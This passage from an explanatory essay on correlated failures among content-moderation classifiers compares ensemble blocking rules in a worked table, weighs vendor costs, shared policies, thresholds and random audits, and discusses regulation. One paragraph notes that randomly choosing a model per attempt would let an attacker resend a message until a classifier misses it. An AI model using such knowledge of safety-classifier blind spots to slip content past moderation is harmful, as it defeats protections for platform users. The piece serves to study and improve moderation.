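This limit holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three classifiers, the limit is 0.2³, or 0.8%, for at least 90% of datasets. Three copies of one classifier would fail together 5% of the time.

The theory covers yes-or-no verdicts and counts only the cases in which every classifier fails. It therefore applies to someone with a harmless post who needs only one forum to publish it, and to a product that blocks a message if any of its classifiers objects. It doesn't apply to a leaked photo, which can do harm if a single classifier misses it. Cohen and colleagues also leave shared pretrained models for future work, and most guard models are built on one.

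Retraining a classifier with different random seeds probably wouldn't be enough to prevent shared failures. When Gomez and colleagues did this with a toxicity classifier, most of its errors seem to have remained. If the only aim is to avoid shared failures, Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the training data between classifiers. Each classifier then learns from fewer examples and may be less accurate, but the classifiers are less likely to fail on the same items.

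### Mixed designs

A deployer can also combine classifiers within one product. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. Each classifier misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

As in the earlier example of plain and indirect messages, a fifth of the harmful messages are indirect, and each classifier misses 42% of those and 2% of the plain ones. One in 20 harmless messages is awkward, such as chemistry homework about poisons. Each classifier wrongly flags 21% of these and 1% of the other harmless messages.

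| Rule | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one classifier | 10 | 198 | 0 |
| Block if either of two flags the message | 4 | 373 | 9,712 |
| Block only if both of two flag it | 16 | 23 | 288 |
| Block if at least two of three flag it | 8 | 59 | 10,363 |

If the deployer blocks whatever either classifier flags, the second one has to check every message that the first one passes. If another vendor runs the second classifier, that vendor receives almost all of the product's traffic. At the prices given earlier, ten million checks a month could add about $600 with hosted Llama Guard 4, or $15,200 with Azure. Running the second classifier locally avoids the extra vendor, but the deployer still has to pay to run it.

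A second classifier helps most when it fails on different messages from the first. A deployer would therefore do better to pair classifiers that work in different ways, such as a small one trained on labelled abuse and a larger one that reads a written policy.

Removing a message only when both classifiers flag it suits a forum where wrongful removals matter more than missed insults. This cuts false alarms from 198 to 23. The second vendor receives only the 288 messages that the first classifier flagged, though many of these will be sensitive.

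Majority voting is a compromise that reduces both kinds of error, but misses fall only from ten to eight because two classifiers often miss the same indirect message. If the errors were unrelated, misses would fall to three. The deployer can save money by using the third classifier only when the other two disagree, which happens for 363 messages.

An ensemble doesn't end monoculture if every platform uses the same one, because any message it misses will get through everywhere. Its main advantage is that it may miss fewer messages than a single classifier.

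Platforms could instead share a classifier but write their own policies for it. A medical forum could allow questions about dangerous doses that a children's game blocks, without sending messages to another vendor. Each platform would have to write and test its own policy, though. They would also all share the model's weaknesses, because a policy against grooming doesn't help if the model can't recognise hints of it.

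Forums that use the same classifier with different thresholds can still miss the same messages. A harmful message that scores 0.2 gets through whether a forum blocks at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A stricter forum catches more messages, but any message that the strictest forum misses also gets through all the others.

Sharing tools may therefore make sense for some kinds of content but not others. Shared fingerprint lists suit known child abuse images, because one remaining copy can spread again and there is little disagreement about what belongs on the list. Varied rules are better suited to insults and political arguments, because someone wrongly blocked on one platform may be able to post on another.

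Random audits can find errors that no classifier reports. Creel and Hellman suggest using people or another classifier to check a random subset of decisions. Suppose a forum with a million messages a month has the error rates in the table's first row. A 1% sample of its blocked messages contains 288, of which about 198 are false alarms. Reading them takes less than two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. Finding harmful messages that the classifier missed takes much longer, because a 1% sample of the messages that passed contains 9,712, of which only about ten are harmful. Reading that sample takes 81 hours.

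If 100 similar forums shared a classifier, each could spend about 49 minutes reading 97 of the messages the classifier let through, and they could combine their findings. This supports Hedden and Raghavan's point that a shared algorithm is easier to audit. But the forums would have to share at least some information about users' messages, and the vendor would have to fix any problems they found. The advantage is also smaller for general testing, because researchers can run the same labelled messages through 100 different classifiers.

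Creel has also proposed choosing at random between equally good models, so that the same people don't lose every time. In moderation, a new random choice for each attempt would let an attacker resend a message until it reached a model that missed it. Assigning each forum a fixed model avoids this, but a user whose post is blocked may reasonably ask why a randomly chosen model made the decision.

Deployers have little reason to choose variety. A forum that picks an unusual classifier has to test it, while much of the benefit goes to people whom other forums have blocked. Bommasani and colleagues think regulation may be necessary when no single organisation causes the problem or can fix it. Creel and Hellman would go further and make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate hiring or lending. A similar ban in moderation would help some wrongly blocked speakers, but it could also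 create more places for leaked photos and other content that only has to get past one classifier.
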